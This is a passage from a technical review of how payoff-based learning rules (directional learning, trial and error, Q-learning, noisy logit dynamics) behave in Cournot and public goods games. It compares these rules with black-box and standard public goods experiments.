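Players who see only their own payoffs cannot do as well. Babichenko (2012), in *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria*, proved that no completely uncoupled rule makes play settle permanently on a pure equilibrium in almost all games that have one. An earlier version with the same title, Babichenko (2010), shows that with finite memory, even the share of rounds spent at equilibrium cannot always approach 100%. Young's rule has finite memory, so "most of the time" is about the best it could achieve. Neither limit applies if players need only come close to equilibrium, meaning that nobody could gain more than a small amount by changing their own action alone.

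Players may also have no reason to adopt a rule that reaches equilibrium. Schipper (2021), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, shows that someone who understands the game can exploit an opponent who uses an uncoupled rule of this kind. In the Cournot example, fixing output at 6 works as well against Young's rule as against win-continue, lose-reverse, so a rule that reaches equilibrium can be just as exploitable as one that stays away from it.

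### Why the outcomes differ

The table compares the rules on the features that could explain why they lead to different places.

| | Win-continue, lose-reverse | Young's trial and error | Regret testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often players try something new | Every round | Rarely, unless discontent | Rarely, during phone calls |
| Whether experiments coincide | Nearly always | Seldom | Seldom |
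| What a player does after a failed experiment | Steps back to the old choice, often continuing past it | Returns to the old choice and stays | Keeps the same hat |
| Inertia | None | High while content | At least a day |
| Response when others change the payoff | Attributes the change to the player's own move | Waits a round, then adjusts expectations or searches | Compares averages over a whole day |

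In the two-player games, the decisive difference is that both players experiment at the same time under win-continue, lose-reverse. The two Cournot firms could keep the directional rule but each change its output in only one round in a hundred, chosen at random, and judge the change by its profit just before and just after. The rival would then stand still during 99% of a firm's changes. If both firms start at the collusive 3 units and one raises its output to 3.5, its profit rises from 18 to 19.25, so its next change is another increase. The rival's profit falls, but the rival has not changed its output and so draws no conclusion about it. The firms climb towards 4 units each, although they still know nothing about the market and still follow the direction that last raised their profit.

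The separate price shocks in Izquierdo and Izquierdo's simulations broke up collusion in a similar way, by making the firms' moves unrelated.

In Nax and Perc's public goods model, inertia matters more, because the neutral rule lets players drift far after a single perturbation. Under Young's rule, a content player keeps playing the same action and returns to it after a single experiment away from equilibrium. Nax and colleagues likewise consider it crucial for convergence that players search differently after gains than after losses.

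The four moods are not essential in simpler games. Young describes a rule he developed with Jason Marden and colleagues, in which players experiment rarely and keep a new action only if it gives a higher payoff. This rule reaches a pure equilibrium in any game where, from every starting point, some sequence of best replies by one player at a time leads to one. Public goods games meet this condition because each player in turn can stop contributing. The moods are needed in games where such sequences may cycle.

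### Learners that take account of the future

Recent work on learning in evolutionary games mostly studies players who look further ahead than directional learners. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work. In its most common model, Q-learning, a player keeps an estimate of what each action is worth in each situation, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes picks at random. After each round, the player moves the estimate for the chosen action towards the payoff received plus γ times the highest estimate for the next situation. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the future counts.

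In some of these models, players see only their own last action, while in others they also see what their neighbours did. In the prisoner's dilemma, Zheng and colleagues report high cooperation when players revise their estimates slowly and give the future a lot of weight. The players sustain it by a form of win-stay, lose-shift, in which each cooperates if both made the same choice in the last round and defects otherwise. In a public goods game on a grid, players who can tell whether cooperators or defectors are more common around them start contributing at a lower R than players who imitate their neighbours.

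This only resembles directional learning, because the players learn the values of actions and can respond to what happened before. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows why the players' cooperation can last. If cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b, win-stay, lose-shift is stable when γ is greater than c/(b − c). In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 3, so γ must exceed one half. A player who defects then gains 1 now but loses more later. Each player is making a best reply once future rounds count, so this cooperation departs from equilibrium only in the one-round game.

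Geng and colleagues also study a case more relevant to directional rules, in which Q-learners see only their own payoffs and treat each round as a separate game. Defection is then always the better action, yet players can keep cooperating most of the time if they start with optimistic enough estimates and choose at random with a probability below 1 − √(c/b). In the same prisoner's dilemma this limit is 42%, and the equations predict cooperation in about 92% of choices when players choose at random 10% of the time.

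Geng and colleagues attribute this to too little exploration and biased estimates. The estimates are biased because the players switch at the same time. When both come to value defection more highly, both start defecting, payoffs fall, and each lowers their estimate of its value. They then return to cooperating before either has learned what defecting earns against a cooperator. As in the collusion theorem, each player blames their own change for a loss that the other's change caused.

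*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds a different effect of exploration. The learners see the state of their environment and their own reward, and exploration pulls them towards choosing all actions equally often. Without exploration, no equilibrium in which everyone mixes all their actions can attract nearby play. In a version of matching pennies with two states, play cycles and becomes chaotic as players give more weight to the future, but enough exploration makes it settle. In a prisoner's dilemma where defection damages the environment, a moderate amount of exploration can lead players to cooperation from any starting point.

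The cycles resemble those of directional learners in matching pennies, but their cause is closer to gradient learning, since these players estimate the value of each action separately. A constant pull towards choosing every action equally often stops the cycles, but it generally moves the resting point away from Nash equilibrium, unless the equilibrium itself gives every action the same probability.

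*Evolution of noisy learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2026) studies a rule closer to learning direction theory. From time to time, a player compares the payoff just received with what the other action would have earned against the same choice by the opponent. This requires knowing the game and seeing the opponent's action. If switching would have gained g, the player switches with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βg)), where β measures sensitivity to payoffs. At β = 0, the player switches half the time. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always earns one more than cooperating, players with β = 1 cooperate 27% of the time in the long run, and players with β = 5 cooperate less than 1% of the time.

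Couto and colleagues then let β evolve, with players who earn more leaving more offspring. In prisoner's dilemmas, β often keeps rising, so noisy learning disappears along with the cooperation it causes. In many snowdrift games, where a player does best by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating against a defector, β settles at a finite value even though the model doesn't penalize a higher β.

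Less sensitive players can earn more in these games because their opponents are more likely to give in. In one example, a player who cooperates while the other defects earns 0.1, and the other earns 1.5. If both defect, both earn 0. An insensitive player in the worse position has little to lose by defecting and often does, after which a more sensitive opponent soon gives in and cooperates. The insensitive player is less likely to leave the better position, where switching would lower its payoff by 0.5. Noisy play can therefore survive because it earns more, so its persistence in such games need not mean that players are unable to learn.

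## Movement towards higher payoff with random error

Players can also stay away from Nash equilibrium because they make mistakes, even if they judge the direction of higher payoff correctly on average. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2004) model this idea in *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium*. They start from Selten's learning direction theory, which gives the direction of a move but not its size. In their model, players move faster where the payoff is steeper, and random error disturbs every move.

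### From single moves to a settled distribution

Over a short time dt, a player's choice x changes by

dx = (slope of expected payoff at x) × dt + σ × dw

Here dw is a random shock with an average of zero, independent of the other players' shocks, and σ sets its size. The player is in effect a gradient learner subject to these shocks, which represent miscalculation, curiosity, boredom and anything else that moves a choice without regard to payoff.

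The slope is the slope of the expected payoff, which averages over everything the other players might do. Anderson and colleagues had in mind experiments in which people meet new partners every round, so that experienced players respond to what others do on average rather than to their latest partner. They do not explain how a player finds the slope, but assume that responses are right on average.

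Because each path is random, the model follows the whole distribution of choices. Suppose players in a public goods game can each contribute any amount from 0 to 1. Let F(x) be the share of choices at or below x, and let the density f(x) measure how crowded the choices are around x. The Fokker-Planck equation, which physicists use for particles that drift and jostle at the same time, gives the change in F:

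rate of change of F(x) = −(slope of expected payoff) × f(x) + ν × (slope of f at x)

The error parameter ν equals σ²/2. The first term is the drift. Contributing costs 1 − R per unit, so the payoff slope is −(1 − R) and players move down past x. More players cross per unit of time where more of them are near x. The second term comes from the shocks, which move equal numbers of players up and down from any point. If more players are just below x than just above it, the shocks move more of them up past x than down.

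If contributions start evenly spread, the shocks have no net effect at first and the drift carries people down. A crowd builds up near zero, and the shocks then carry more people out of it than into it. The distribution stops changing when the two flows cancel at every x, which happens when

f(x) is proportional to exp(expected payoff at x / ν)

This is the logit formula, which economists had long used to describe imperfect choice. It makes better choices more likely but gives every choice some probability. A player's expected payoff generally depends on what the others do, so a logit equilibrium is a set of distributions that satisfies the formula for all players at once. It is a continuous-choice version of the quantal response equilibrium that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995. Choices generally approach a Nash equilibrium as ν approaches zero and spread evenly over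 the whole range as ν grows.

### Contributions when mistakes are cheap

In the public goods game the others' contributions raise a player's payoff by the same amount whatever the player does, so they drop out of the formula. The density is proportional to exp(−(1 − R)x/ν), an exponential curve cut off at 0 and 1, and the average contribution is

ν/(1 − R) − 1/(exp((1 − R)/ν) − 1)

The table gives this average as a share of the budget. The Nash equilibrium is zero throughout.

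| Error parameter ν | R = 0.3 | R = 0.5 | R = 0.7 | R = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7% | 10% | 16% | 34% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 31% | 38% | 46% |
| 1 | 44% | 46% | 48% | 49% |

Contributions rise with R even though the shocks are equally large at every R. At R = 0.3, a player whose contribution has strayed upwards loses 0.7 per unit and moves back quickly, while at R = 0.7 the player loses only 0.3 per unit and moves back more slowly. People therefore stray further, and for longer, when errors cost them less, which is the error-cost explanation of the effect of R.

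The model can also explain why contributions decline over time. *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games* (Anderson, Goeree and Holt, 1998) notes that first contributions usually average about half the budget. In the model, the average then falls to its logit level and stays there, so the departure from Nash equilibrium lasts as long as the errors do.

### Why errors near a boundary do not cancel out

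Random errors need not average out, though Claudia Keser argued that they would in her own experiment. Players had 20 tokens, and the dominant strategy was to contribute 7. They contributed 8.9 on average over the last five of 25 rounds, and she reasoned that errors in both directions would have left the average at 7.

This reasoning is clearly wrong when the equilibrium is zero. Nobody can contribute less than nothing, so a downward shock to someone at zero has no effect, while an upward shock raises the average. The same effect occurs, more weakly, wherever the equilibrium is not in the middle of the range of possible contributions. In Keser's game, errors could go up to 13 tokens above the equilibrium but only 7 below. Anderson and colleagues prove for linear and quadratic public goods games that the average contribution in logit equilibrium always lies between the Nash equilibrium and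 half the budget.

Experiments by Mark Isaac and James Walker fit this pattern. When they placed the equilibrium at the midpoint of the range, average contributions stayed close to it. When they placed it 19 tokens above or below the midpoint, average contributions fell between the midpoint and the equilibrium.

The size of the effect tests this explanation more strictly than its direction does. To move the average in Keser's game from 7 to 8.9, the errors would need a standard deviation of almost 9 tokens before the limits on contributions cut them off. Contributions of 0 would then be nearly three quarters as common as contributions of 7, but we cannot check this from the average alone.

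Errors can also look like collusion. Suppose the two Cournot firms from earlier, with a price of 12 minus total output, can each choose any output from 0 to 6. The Nash output of 4 is above the midpoint, so errors pull the average down. With ν = 8, each firm would average about 3.6 units, which an observer might mistake for partly successful collusion. If the limit were 10 units, with the same price formula, errors would push the average above 4. Anyone who interprets low output in an experiment as cooperation therefore has to check which outputs the experimenter allowed.

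### Potential games

At a logit equilibrium, the distribution of choices stops changing, but players might never reach one. Anderson and colleagues prove that they always reach one in a potential game. Such a game has a single function V of everyone's choices that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever only that player changes their choice. A player who moves towards a higher payoff therefore also increases V.

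For the Cournot market, with outputs a and b,

V = 12(a + b) − a² − b² − ab

The potential V is higher at the Nash equilibrium of 4 units each (48) than at the collusive 3 units each (45), even though joint profit is lower (32 compared with 36). This is because V combines the firms' separate incentives rather than measuring their common interest. Without errors, these incentives lead to the Nash equilibrium.

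With errors, V alone no longer rises all the time, because shocks keep knocking players off its peak. The proof uses a Liapunov function, a quantity that can only rise until the process comes to rest:

L = expected value of V + sum over players of ν × entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a player's choices are and is highest when all choices are equally likely. In the public goods game with R = 0.7 and ν = 0.2, L (leaving out constants) is −0.15 per player when contributions are evenly spread from 0 to 1. When they are evenly spread from 0 to 0.1, the potential is higher but the entropy is much lower, so L is −0.48. The logit distribution gives the highest possible L, −0.13.

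Anderson and colleagues show that L never falls and has an upper limit, so the distributions must settle, and they can settle only at a logit equilibrium. If a game has several logit equilibria, the starting point determines which one players reach. The linear public goods game has only one, so players reach it from any starting point.

Linear public goods games, Cournot markets with linear demand and symmetric games with two players and two actions are all potential games. Anderson and colleagues extend the last group to asymmetric games by rescaling one player's payoffs, but this does not work for every asymmetric game. In matching pennies, an increase in B's probability of heads makes heads more attractive to A, while an increase in A's makes heads less attractive to B. In a potential game, these two effects would have the same sign, and rescaling B's payoffs cannot change the sign of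 B's response without also reversing B's preferences. The proof therefore does not cover matching pennies, the game in which other directional learners cycle.

The mathematics is harder outside potential games. *Parameterized Methods for Game Dynamics* (2026) proves that when players have different payoff functions, the Fokker-Planck equation does not generally describe the steepest climb of any single function, and develops a numerical method for such games.

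### Errors or misread payoffs

Under win-continue, lose-reverse, a player who raises a contribution at the same time as others may wrongly credit the resulting gain to their own increase. Players in Anderson and colleagues' model never make this mistake; they respond to feedback that is correct on average, and random shocks cause the entire departure from equilibrium. Both accounts predict higher contributions at higher R.

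One way to tell them apart is to study a decision without feedback, where there is no payoff to misread. In the one-sheet experiment by Goeree and colleagues, a token was worth 5 cents if kept. A contributed token paid one amount to its owner and another to each other group member, and the experimenters varied the two amounts separately. In groups of four, with the others' return fixed at 2 cents, raising the owner's return from 2 to 4 cents increased the average contribution from 4.9 to 10.7 tokens out of 25. With their estimated error parameter, errors alone would produce contributions of about 5 tokens at the lower return and 10 at the higher.

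That is good evidence that cost matters without any learning, but it does not prove that the contributions were mistakes. People who value others' gains would also give more when giving is cheaper, and some participants clearly did value them. When the others' return rose from 2 to 6 cents while the owner's stayed at 2 cents, contributions rose from 4.9 to 10.5 tokens, which errors alone cannot explain.

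The single-decision study by Struwe and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the error-cost explanation. With ν = 0.2, the formula predicts a rise from 28% to 42% between R = 0.4 and R = 0.8, but they found no significant effect. The adjustment model can explain this because people who have not yet begun to adjust need not be at the logit equilibrium. With that explanation, however, it cannot also explain the large effect in the one-sheet experiment.

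Group size should also distinguish the accounts. With R fixed, selfish players who only make errors contribute the same in groups of any size. Misreading becomes more common in larger groups, and the earlier calculation of what players learn from a switch showed that group size matters most when R is low. In the data that Anderson and colleagues analysed in 1998, average contributions at R = 0.3 rose from 6% to 23% to 58% as groups grew from 4 to 10 to 40 players, while group size had no visible effect at R = 0.75.

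Anderson and colleagues explain the rise at R = 0.3 by adding altruism. They estimate that people value a dollar for someone else at 6.7 cents. In a group of 40, contributing a dollar therefore brings its owner 78 cents' worth of satisfaction from the others' gains, more than the 70 cents it costs. But by the same estimate, contributions at R = 0.75 should rise steeply between groups of 4 and 10. They do not, and Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not explain why. Misreading fits the contrast between the two values of R better, though in Nax and Perc's model it cannot account for a lasting average above one half.

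Three changes to an experiment would give a cleaner test:

- **Showing others' contributions.** Someone who knows the payoff formula and sees what the others gave can work out which part of a gain was their own doing. Misreading should disappear, while errors of other kinds should remain.
- **Letting one player change at a time.** This should also remove misreading, while in the error model the timing makes no difference.
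- **Multiplying all payoffs by ten.** In the error model this strengthens the drift but not the shocks, and at R = 0.7 and ν = 0.2 the average contribution would drop from 38% to 7%. Win-continue, lose-reverse uses only the sign of a change in payoff, so play would stay the same.

None of these tests is conclusive. More information may also reduce ordinary mistakes. Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea (2017), in *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation*, found that people in a competitive environment cooperated less in the long run when they had information about their own payoffs. Either account could explain this result. Changing one player at a time would not remove all of the deviation in Nax and Perc's model, because much of the movement is random. Errors may grow with the stakes, in which case multiplying the payoffs would change little under either account.

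### Can an error parameter fit anything?

A model with random errors may fit data too easily. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that if researchers can freely choose the distribution of errors, a quantal response equilibrium can match any behaviour in any single game, provided every action has some chance of being played. This holds even if the errors must average zero and be independent across actions.

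An example from the reply to their work shows how random errors can lead a player to choose the worse option most of the time. Suppose one option pays 1 and another pays 2. A player misjudges the first by +2 nine times out of ten and by −18 the tenth time, so the errors average zero. The player therefore values the first option at 3, and picks it, 90% of the time.

The reply came from Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, who had read an earlier version of the proof. They accept it but rule out such errors with four conditions:

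1. Every action has some chance.
2. Small changes in payoff do not make the probabilities jump.
3. An action becomes more likely when its own payoff rises.
4. Actions with higher expected payoffs are more likely than actions with lower ones.

In one game with a mixed equilibrium, these conditions exclude five sixths of all possible outcomes, whatever the exact form of the errors.

The conditions are also restrictive in the public goods game. When R is below 1, a smaller contribution always pays more, so by the fourth condition it must also be more likely, and the average contribution cannot exceed half the budget. In the experiment by van den Berg and colleagues, participants contributed about 63% when R was above 0.7. No error distribution that meets the conditions can produce this if players care only about their own money. If players are altruistic, those in these groups of three would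 have to value another player's dollar at more than 21 cents to contribute even half their budget on average at R = 0.7. That is about twice the value Goeree and colleagues estimated from the one-sheet experiment.

The logit form is stricter still because it has only one free parameter, ν. Researchers can estimate ν at one value of R and use it to predict the averages at all the others. If they estimate ν separately for each R, however, the model can match any average between zero and one half, so it no longer predicts anything about the effect of R. Haile and colleagues recommend tests that hold the parameter fixed across games, and observe that most studies had estimated a new one for each treatment. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* reports lottery-like choices in which errors did not shrink as payoffs rose from a few dollars to several hundred, so a constant ν may be wrong when stakes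 differ widely.

*Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) tests inequalities that must hold across a series of games, without choosing a form for the errors. It rejects the hypothesis for the pooled data from an experiment on variants of matching pennies, but fails to reject it for over half of the participants.

Even a good fit to settled play would not show that people had learned directionally, because a different process has a resting state that also satisfies a logit formula. *Nonexchangeable logit dynamics with cost constraints* (2026) starts from this process, in which players who revise a choice draw a new one from the whole range, with better choices more likely, instead of moving step by step. To tell the two processes apart, an experimenter has to record how each person's choice changes from one round to the next.

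## Experiments in which players do not know the game

In a black-box experiment, people see only their own choices and payoffs, and nobody tells them they are in a game. They cannot imitate anyone, repay generosity or work out what another choice would have earned, so any systematic pattern in their adjustments must be a response to their own payoffs. These experiments therefore directly test win-continue, lose-reverse. They cannot test Selten's learning direction theory, which applies only to people who understand the situation they are in.

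Nax and colleagues ran such an experiment with 236 people in 16 sessions. Each person made 20 decisions in each of four public goods games. In every round, a computer sorted the 12 or 16 people in a session into new groups of four and gave each person 40 coins. Each contributed coin returned R coins to every member of the group. In half of the games R was 0.4, so contributing a coin cost its owner a net 0.6 coins and the dominant strategy was to contribute nothing. In the other half R was 1.6, so contributing a coin earned its owner a net 0.6 coins and the dominant strategy was to contribute all 40. If everyone played the dominant strategy, each person would earn 40 coins a round when R was 0.4 and 256 when it was 1.6.

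The games came with three different amounts of information:

- **Black box.** The instructions described a box that turned the coins put into it into some other number of coins, using a mathematical function with a random component. Players saw only what they got back.
- **Standard.** Players knew the rules and saw what the members of their group had contributed.
- **Enhanced.** Players also saw what the other members had earned, which anyone who understood the rules could have calculated.

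Everyone played the black box and one of the other two conditions, each at both returns. The main analysis uses the eight sessions that began with the black box, in which 124 people made 4,960 decisions without having seen the rules.

### Five responses to a gain or a loss

Nax and colleagues took five behaviours from existing theories and checked for each one separately, rather than fitting a complete learning model to these decisions. The table shows how people in the black box behaved after their payoff rose or stayed the same, and after it fell. Sizes are in coins, and the last four rows leave out people who repeated their contribution.

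| Behaviour | Payoff steady or up | Payoff down |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the last contribution | 33% | 23% |
| Returned to the contribution before last | 8% | 21% |
| Average size of a change | 9.2 | 11.4 |
| Standard deviation of changes | 13.6 | 15.6 |
| Average next change after an increase | −1.6 | −6.5 |
| Average next change after a decrease | +2.5 | +5.5 |

All five differences were statistically significant at the 1% level (the last two rows together make up the directional bias). People kept the same choice more often after a gain. After a loss, they searched more widely and were more likely to undo their last change, much as in Young's trial and error.

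They also reacted to changes that they had not caused. If a person contributed the same amount twice and the payoff still changed, somebody else must have caused the change. Such a fall made the person 13% more likely to try something new than a rise did. Players in Young's model also respond to such falls, but only after waiting a round to see whether the fall lasts. Win-continue, lose-reverse does not specify a direction to move in when a player's contribution has not changed.

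After an increase, the next change in contribution was 4.9 coins higher if the increase had paid off than if it had not. After a decrease, the next change was 3.0 coins lower if the decrease had paid off. Both differences have the sign that directional learning predicts, and they hardly change when Nax and colleagues control for the person, the group and the round. But on average, people did not keep raising their contributions after an increase that paid off. They lowered them by 1.6 coins, much less than after an increase that did not pay off.

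Some reversals are bound to happen, because a contribution that has just risen is likely to be high and has more room to fall. Chance can also produce the same pattern as the bias, as it did in the bidding experiment of Selten and colleagues. At R = 0.4, a large increase is more likely than a small one to lower the payoff, and it also leaves the contribution with more room to fall. If everyone chose contributions uniformly at random between 0 and 40, the next change after an increase would average about 3.3 coins lower following a loss than following a gain. At R = 1.6, a large increase tends to raise the payoff, and the difference would be about 0.9 coins in the opposite direction. When the two returns are pooled, as in the table, chance alone would produce a bias of less than one coin. The measured biases of 4.9 and 3.0 are clearly larger.

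*Confusion and learning in the voluntary contributions game* (Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber, 2013) provides a stricter test. In its model, a player's next contribution is closer to whichever of the last two contributions paid more. Uniformly random contributions would pass this test only half the time, so it is harder to pass by luck. An earlier version of the black-box study by Nax and colleagues reports that the low-return black-box data also fit this model. However, at R = 0.4 the lower of two contributions usually pays more, so a group whose contributions were falling for any reason would tend to pass.

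People also moved in much bigger and less regular steps than the players in most of the mathematical models. Their changes averaged about 10 coins, a quarter of the budget. They chose multiples of five in 62% of decisions and multiples of ten in half of all decisions. Large steps keep a population away from equilibrium in Nax and Perc's simulations, but steps that vary from round to round can push firms back towards it in the Cournot simulations. Real players' steps were both large and variable, so neither set of simulations reliably predicts where they would end up.

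### When players know the rules

Nax and colleagues conclude that all five behaviours persist when people know the game. That is a fair summary for four of them, although informed players generally repeated their contributions more often. For directional bias, the regressions support only half of the claim. The table shows the effect, in coins, of a steady or rising payoff on the next change in contribution. The middle row covers people who played the black box after the ordinary game.

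| Condition | After an increase | After a decrease |
|---|---|---|
| Black box first | +4.5 | −3.1 |
| Black box after the ordinary game | +5.2 | −2.4 |
| Standard and enhanced | +4.0 | −0.5 |

For informed players, the effect after a decrease was too small to distinguish from zero. Directional learning does not explain why they would keep reacting to a successful increase but stop reacting to a successful decrease.

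Reciprocity could explain this. In the ordinary game, a player's payoff usually rises because others have contributed more, and someone who likes to match others' generosity would then contribute more too. If the player had just raised their own contribution, matching and the directional rule both lead them to raise it again. If they had just lowered it, the two effects work in opposite directions and may cancel out. Assuming the directional effect is equally strong in both cases, the figures imply about 3.8 coins of directional learning and 0.7 of matching in the black box, against 2.2 and 1.7 for informed players. This calculation is rough and its assumption is untested, but it would mean that knowing the rules weakens directional learning without removing it.

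The matching part has some independent support. In *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, Burton-Chellew and West (2022) report on a joint analysis with Nax of individual behaviour in the same three conditions. People responded to their own payoffs in every condition, but they responded to their groupmates' contributions only when they could not also see their groupmates' payoffs.

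That last result is hard to explain with learning direction theory. It predicts that informed players at R = 0.4 should lower their contributions at much the same rate after a gain as after a loss, because a smaller contribution would have earned more in both cases. They did not, so either they had not fully understood the rules they were given or they were reacting to other people.

### Contributions at a low and a high return

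Burton-Chellew and West first used these data to compare average contributions. At the low return, people in the black box contributed 40% to 50% of their coins at first and about 15% by the end. People in the standard game did almost exactly the same. In both conditions, most people contributed nothing in the last round, while about 4% contributed everything. Contributions were lower in the enhanced condition than in the standard one, even though the extra information was redundant.

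Players therefore came fairly close to the Nash equilibrium of zero without knowing that there was anyone to cooperate with. This is the main evidence that ordinary players might also contribute out of ignorance at first and stop as they learn. Burton-Chellew and West accept that it is not proof, since two groups can follow the same average path for different reasons.

At the high return, where contributing everything was best, people did much worse. Nax and colleagues report that contributions polarized. Some people apparently discovered that they should contribute all 40 coins, and others never did. Play also differed more between the information conditions than at the low return, and more information sometimes even reduced use of the dominant strategy.

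A player's own incentive is equally strong at both returns, since each contributed coin loses the player 0.6 in one game and gains the player 0.6 in the other. If people responded to that incentive with random error, as in the logit model, contributions at the high return would settle as far below 40 as contributions at the low return settled above zero, but the two distances differed.

Suppose a player goes from contributing nothing to contributing all 40 coins, and each of the three partners is equally likely to contribute everything or nothing. The switch alone lowers the player's payoff by 24 coins at R = 0.4 and raises it by 24 at R = 1.6. Each extra partner who contributes everything adds 16 coins at the low return and 64 at the high return. At the low return, the switch looks like a success only if at least two more partners contribute than before, which happens 11% of the time. At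 the high return, it looks like a failure if at least one fewer partner contributes, which happens 34% of the time. Players at the high return therefore receive the wrong signal about three times as often.

Neither generosity nor a lack of it can explain the shortfall at the high return, because contributing is better for the player and for everyone else. Burton-Chellew and West point to other experiments with R above 1, where many people also fail to contribute fully at first and then increase their contributions only moderately. They suggest that, besides the noise, another cause may be that people notice a loss more readily than a missed gain, and a contribution at R > 1 never makes a loss. Spite can't explain the shortfall in the black box, because people there didn't know that there were other players. It could play a role when players know the rules, since each coin gives every other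 member 1.6 and its owner a net gain of only 0.6, so someone who wanted to finish ahead of the others would hold back.

Here, at least, players miss an equilibrium that would benefit them all because they misread their payoffs, as Nax and Perc's model also predicts for R above 1. This is the clearest sign in these data that directional learners fall short of equilibrium, though they may only have been learning slowly.

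### The same rule as a cause of decline

Nax and Perc use directional learning to explain why people keep contributing, while the black-box studies, which Nax co-authored, use largely the same rule to explain why people stop. The two claims are compatible only because the rule leads to different outcomes depending on how other people's moves relate to a player's own.

When the others' moves are unrelated to a player's own, the player follows their own incentive in the long run, which at R = 0.4 is to contribute less. Players can reinforce each other's contributions only if those who change together stay together for the next round, which reshuffling makes unlikely. In a session of 16, two players who have just gained from contributing together have a one in five chance of sharing a group in the next round. The chance that all four members of a group stay together is 1 in 455.

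Reshuffling also changes payoffs even when nobody changes their behaviour. In a polarized session, a player may meet three full contributors in one round and none in the next. Most of the variation in payoffs then comes from the draw of partners and is unrelated to the player's own choices, like the separate price shocks in the Cournot simulations.

Some coordination could survive reshuffling if all the players in a session moved in the same direction, since everyone would then meet more generous partners in any group. Mixing players between groups made little difference in Nax and Perc's simulations, but much of the departure from equilibrium there comes from random drift, which reshuffling does not stop. A decline in reshuffled groups is therefore weak evidence against joint reinforcement.

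Twenty rounds are also too few to show where contributions would settle. The average of 15% in the last round might have continued falling to zero or stayed where it was. The individual decisions suggest that most of the group had already reached zero, since most people were contributing nothing and the average came from a minority. But people also repeated their contributions more often as the game went on. If people gradually stop experimenting, contributions can settle before everyone has found the best choice, and this may have happened among the polarized players at the high return.

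People may also change how they learn. In the long-run experiment by Huck and colleagues, which compared competitors with and without information about their payoffs, people began with naive rules of thumb and later replaced them with better adapted ones. If something similar happens in public goods games, a rule based on the first 20 rounds will wrongly predict where play settles, however well it fits those rounds.

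### Computer partners and longer games

Later black-box experiments separated individual learning from group effects and let some people play for longer. As part of their study of 237 published games, Burton-Chellew and West had 216 people play in three black boxes with real partners for 16 rounds. The black boxes used groups of three with R = 0.4, groups of three with R = 0.8, and groups of twelve with R = 0.4.

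In 2020, Burton-Chellew and West repeated this experiment with 222 new participants, but replaced everyone's partners with computer players that contributed a random number of coins from 0 to 20. The computer players did not learn or react, so joint reinforcement was impossible. Some participants played 40 rounds instead of 16. The table gives the average contribution in the last round, out of 20 coins, for participants in their first black box.

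| Group size and R | Human partners, 16 rounds | Computer partners, 16 rounds | Computer partners, 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 players, R = 0.4 | 3.0 | 4.7 | Not run |
| 3 players, R = 0.8 | 10.1 | 9.4 | 6.2 |
| 12 players, R = 0.4 | 10.3 | 9.7 | 5.4 |

The rows for groups of 3 and 12 with R = 0.4 help to separate misread payoffs from the logit model, two explanations that are usually hard to tell apart. A contributed coin costs the player 0.6 in both group sizes, so mistakes are equally expensive. Yet after 16 rounds, people in the large groups were still contributing about half of their coins, while those in the small groups had come down to between 15% and 24%. Altruism cannot explain the gap, since nobody knew that the coins helped anyone. Misread payoffs can explain it, because the effect of a player's own coins is harder to detect in a larger group. The logit model predicts no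 gap, because group size makes no difference to its selfish players.

The comparison between human and computer partners comes closer to testing joint reinforcement. Burton-Chellew and West analyse each human group as a single independent unit, which implies that its members stayed together and so had a chance to reinforce each other, which reshuffled players mostly lack. None of the differences between human and computer partners was significant, and Burton-Chellew and West conclude from this that people can learn just as well by themselves and that researchers can use either method.

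Groups of three with R = 0.8 are the interesting case for whether contributions last, because if one player adds a coin, the other two need to add only a little over a quarter of a coin between them for the first player's payoff to rise. With human partners, contributions in this box increased slightly over the 16 rounds, and the trend was just significant (p = 0.046). With computer partners the trend was lower, but not significantly so. One borderline result among three boxes may well be chance, but joint reinforcement would also look like this at an early stage. The final contributions do not settle the matter either, because the margin of error allows human groups to have contributed anything from 2 coins less to about 3.5 coins more than people with computer partners.

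The longer games show that much of the apparent failure to learn was slow learning. After 16 rounds, contributions at R = 0.8 and in groups of twelve looked stuck at about half of the budget. After 40 rounds, they had fallen to 31% and 27%, respectively. Burton-Chellew and West found no significant difference between the rates of decline in short and long games, so there was no sign of contributions levelling off. At the same average pace, they would have reached zero after roughly another 50 to 65 rounds, but nobody knows whether the decline would have continued.

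People's beliefs changed too. At the end, Burton-Chellew and West asked participants whether there was a best number of coins to put in the box and, if so, what it was. At R = 0.8, the average answer was 8.9 coins after 16 rounds and 3.5 after 40. Even after 40 rounds, only 24 of the 46 participants thought there was a best number.

Burton-Chellew and West ran the 40-round games only with computer partners, which contributed at random, so in the long run players could only learn to contribute less. The missing experiment would keep people in fixed groups in the black box for a hundred rounds or more, at a high R below 1, and compare them with people whose partners are computers. If joint reinforcement holds contributions up, they should level off in the groups of people and continue towards zero among those with computer partners.

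### Whether the black box changes the task

The argument for this method is that it removes every motive except a person's own earnings. Nax and colleagues argue that people in the box can learn only from their payoffs, so researchers can't confuse this learning with forecasts of what others will do. They argue that the method also rules out imitation, fairness and concern for others. Some evidence suggests that participants saw the situation this way. When Burton-Chellew and West asked the 216 people with human partners what the experiment was about, only five mentioned anything that could count as social.

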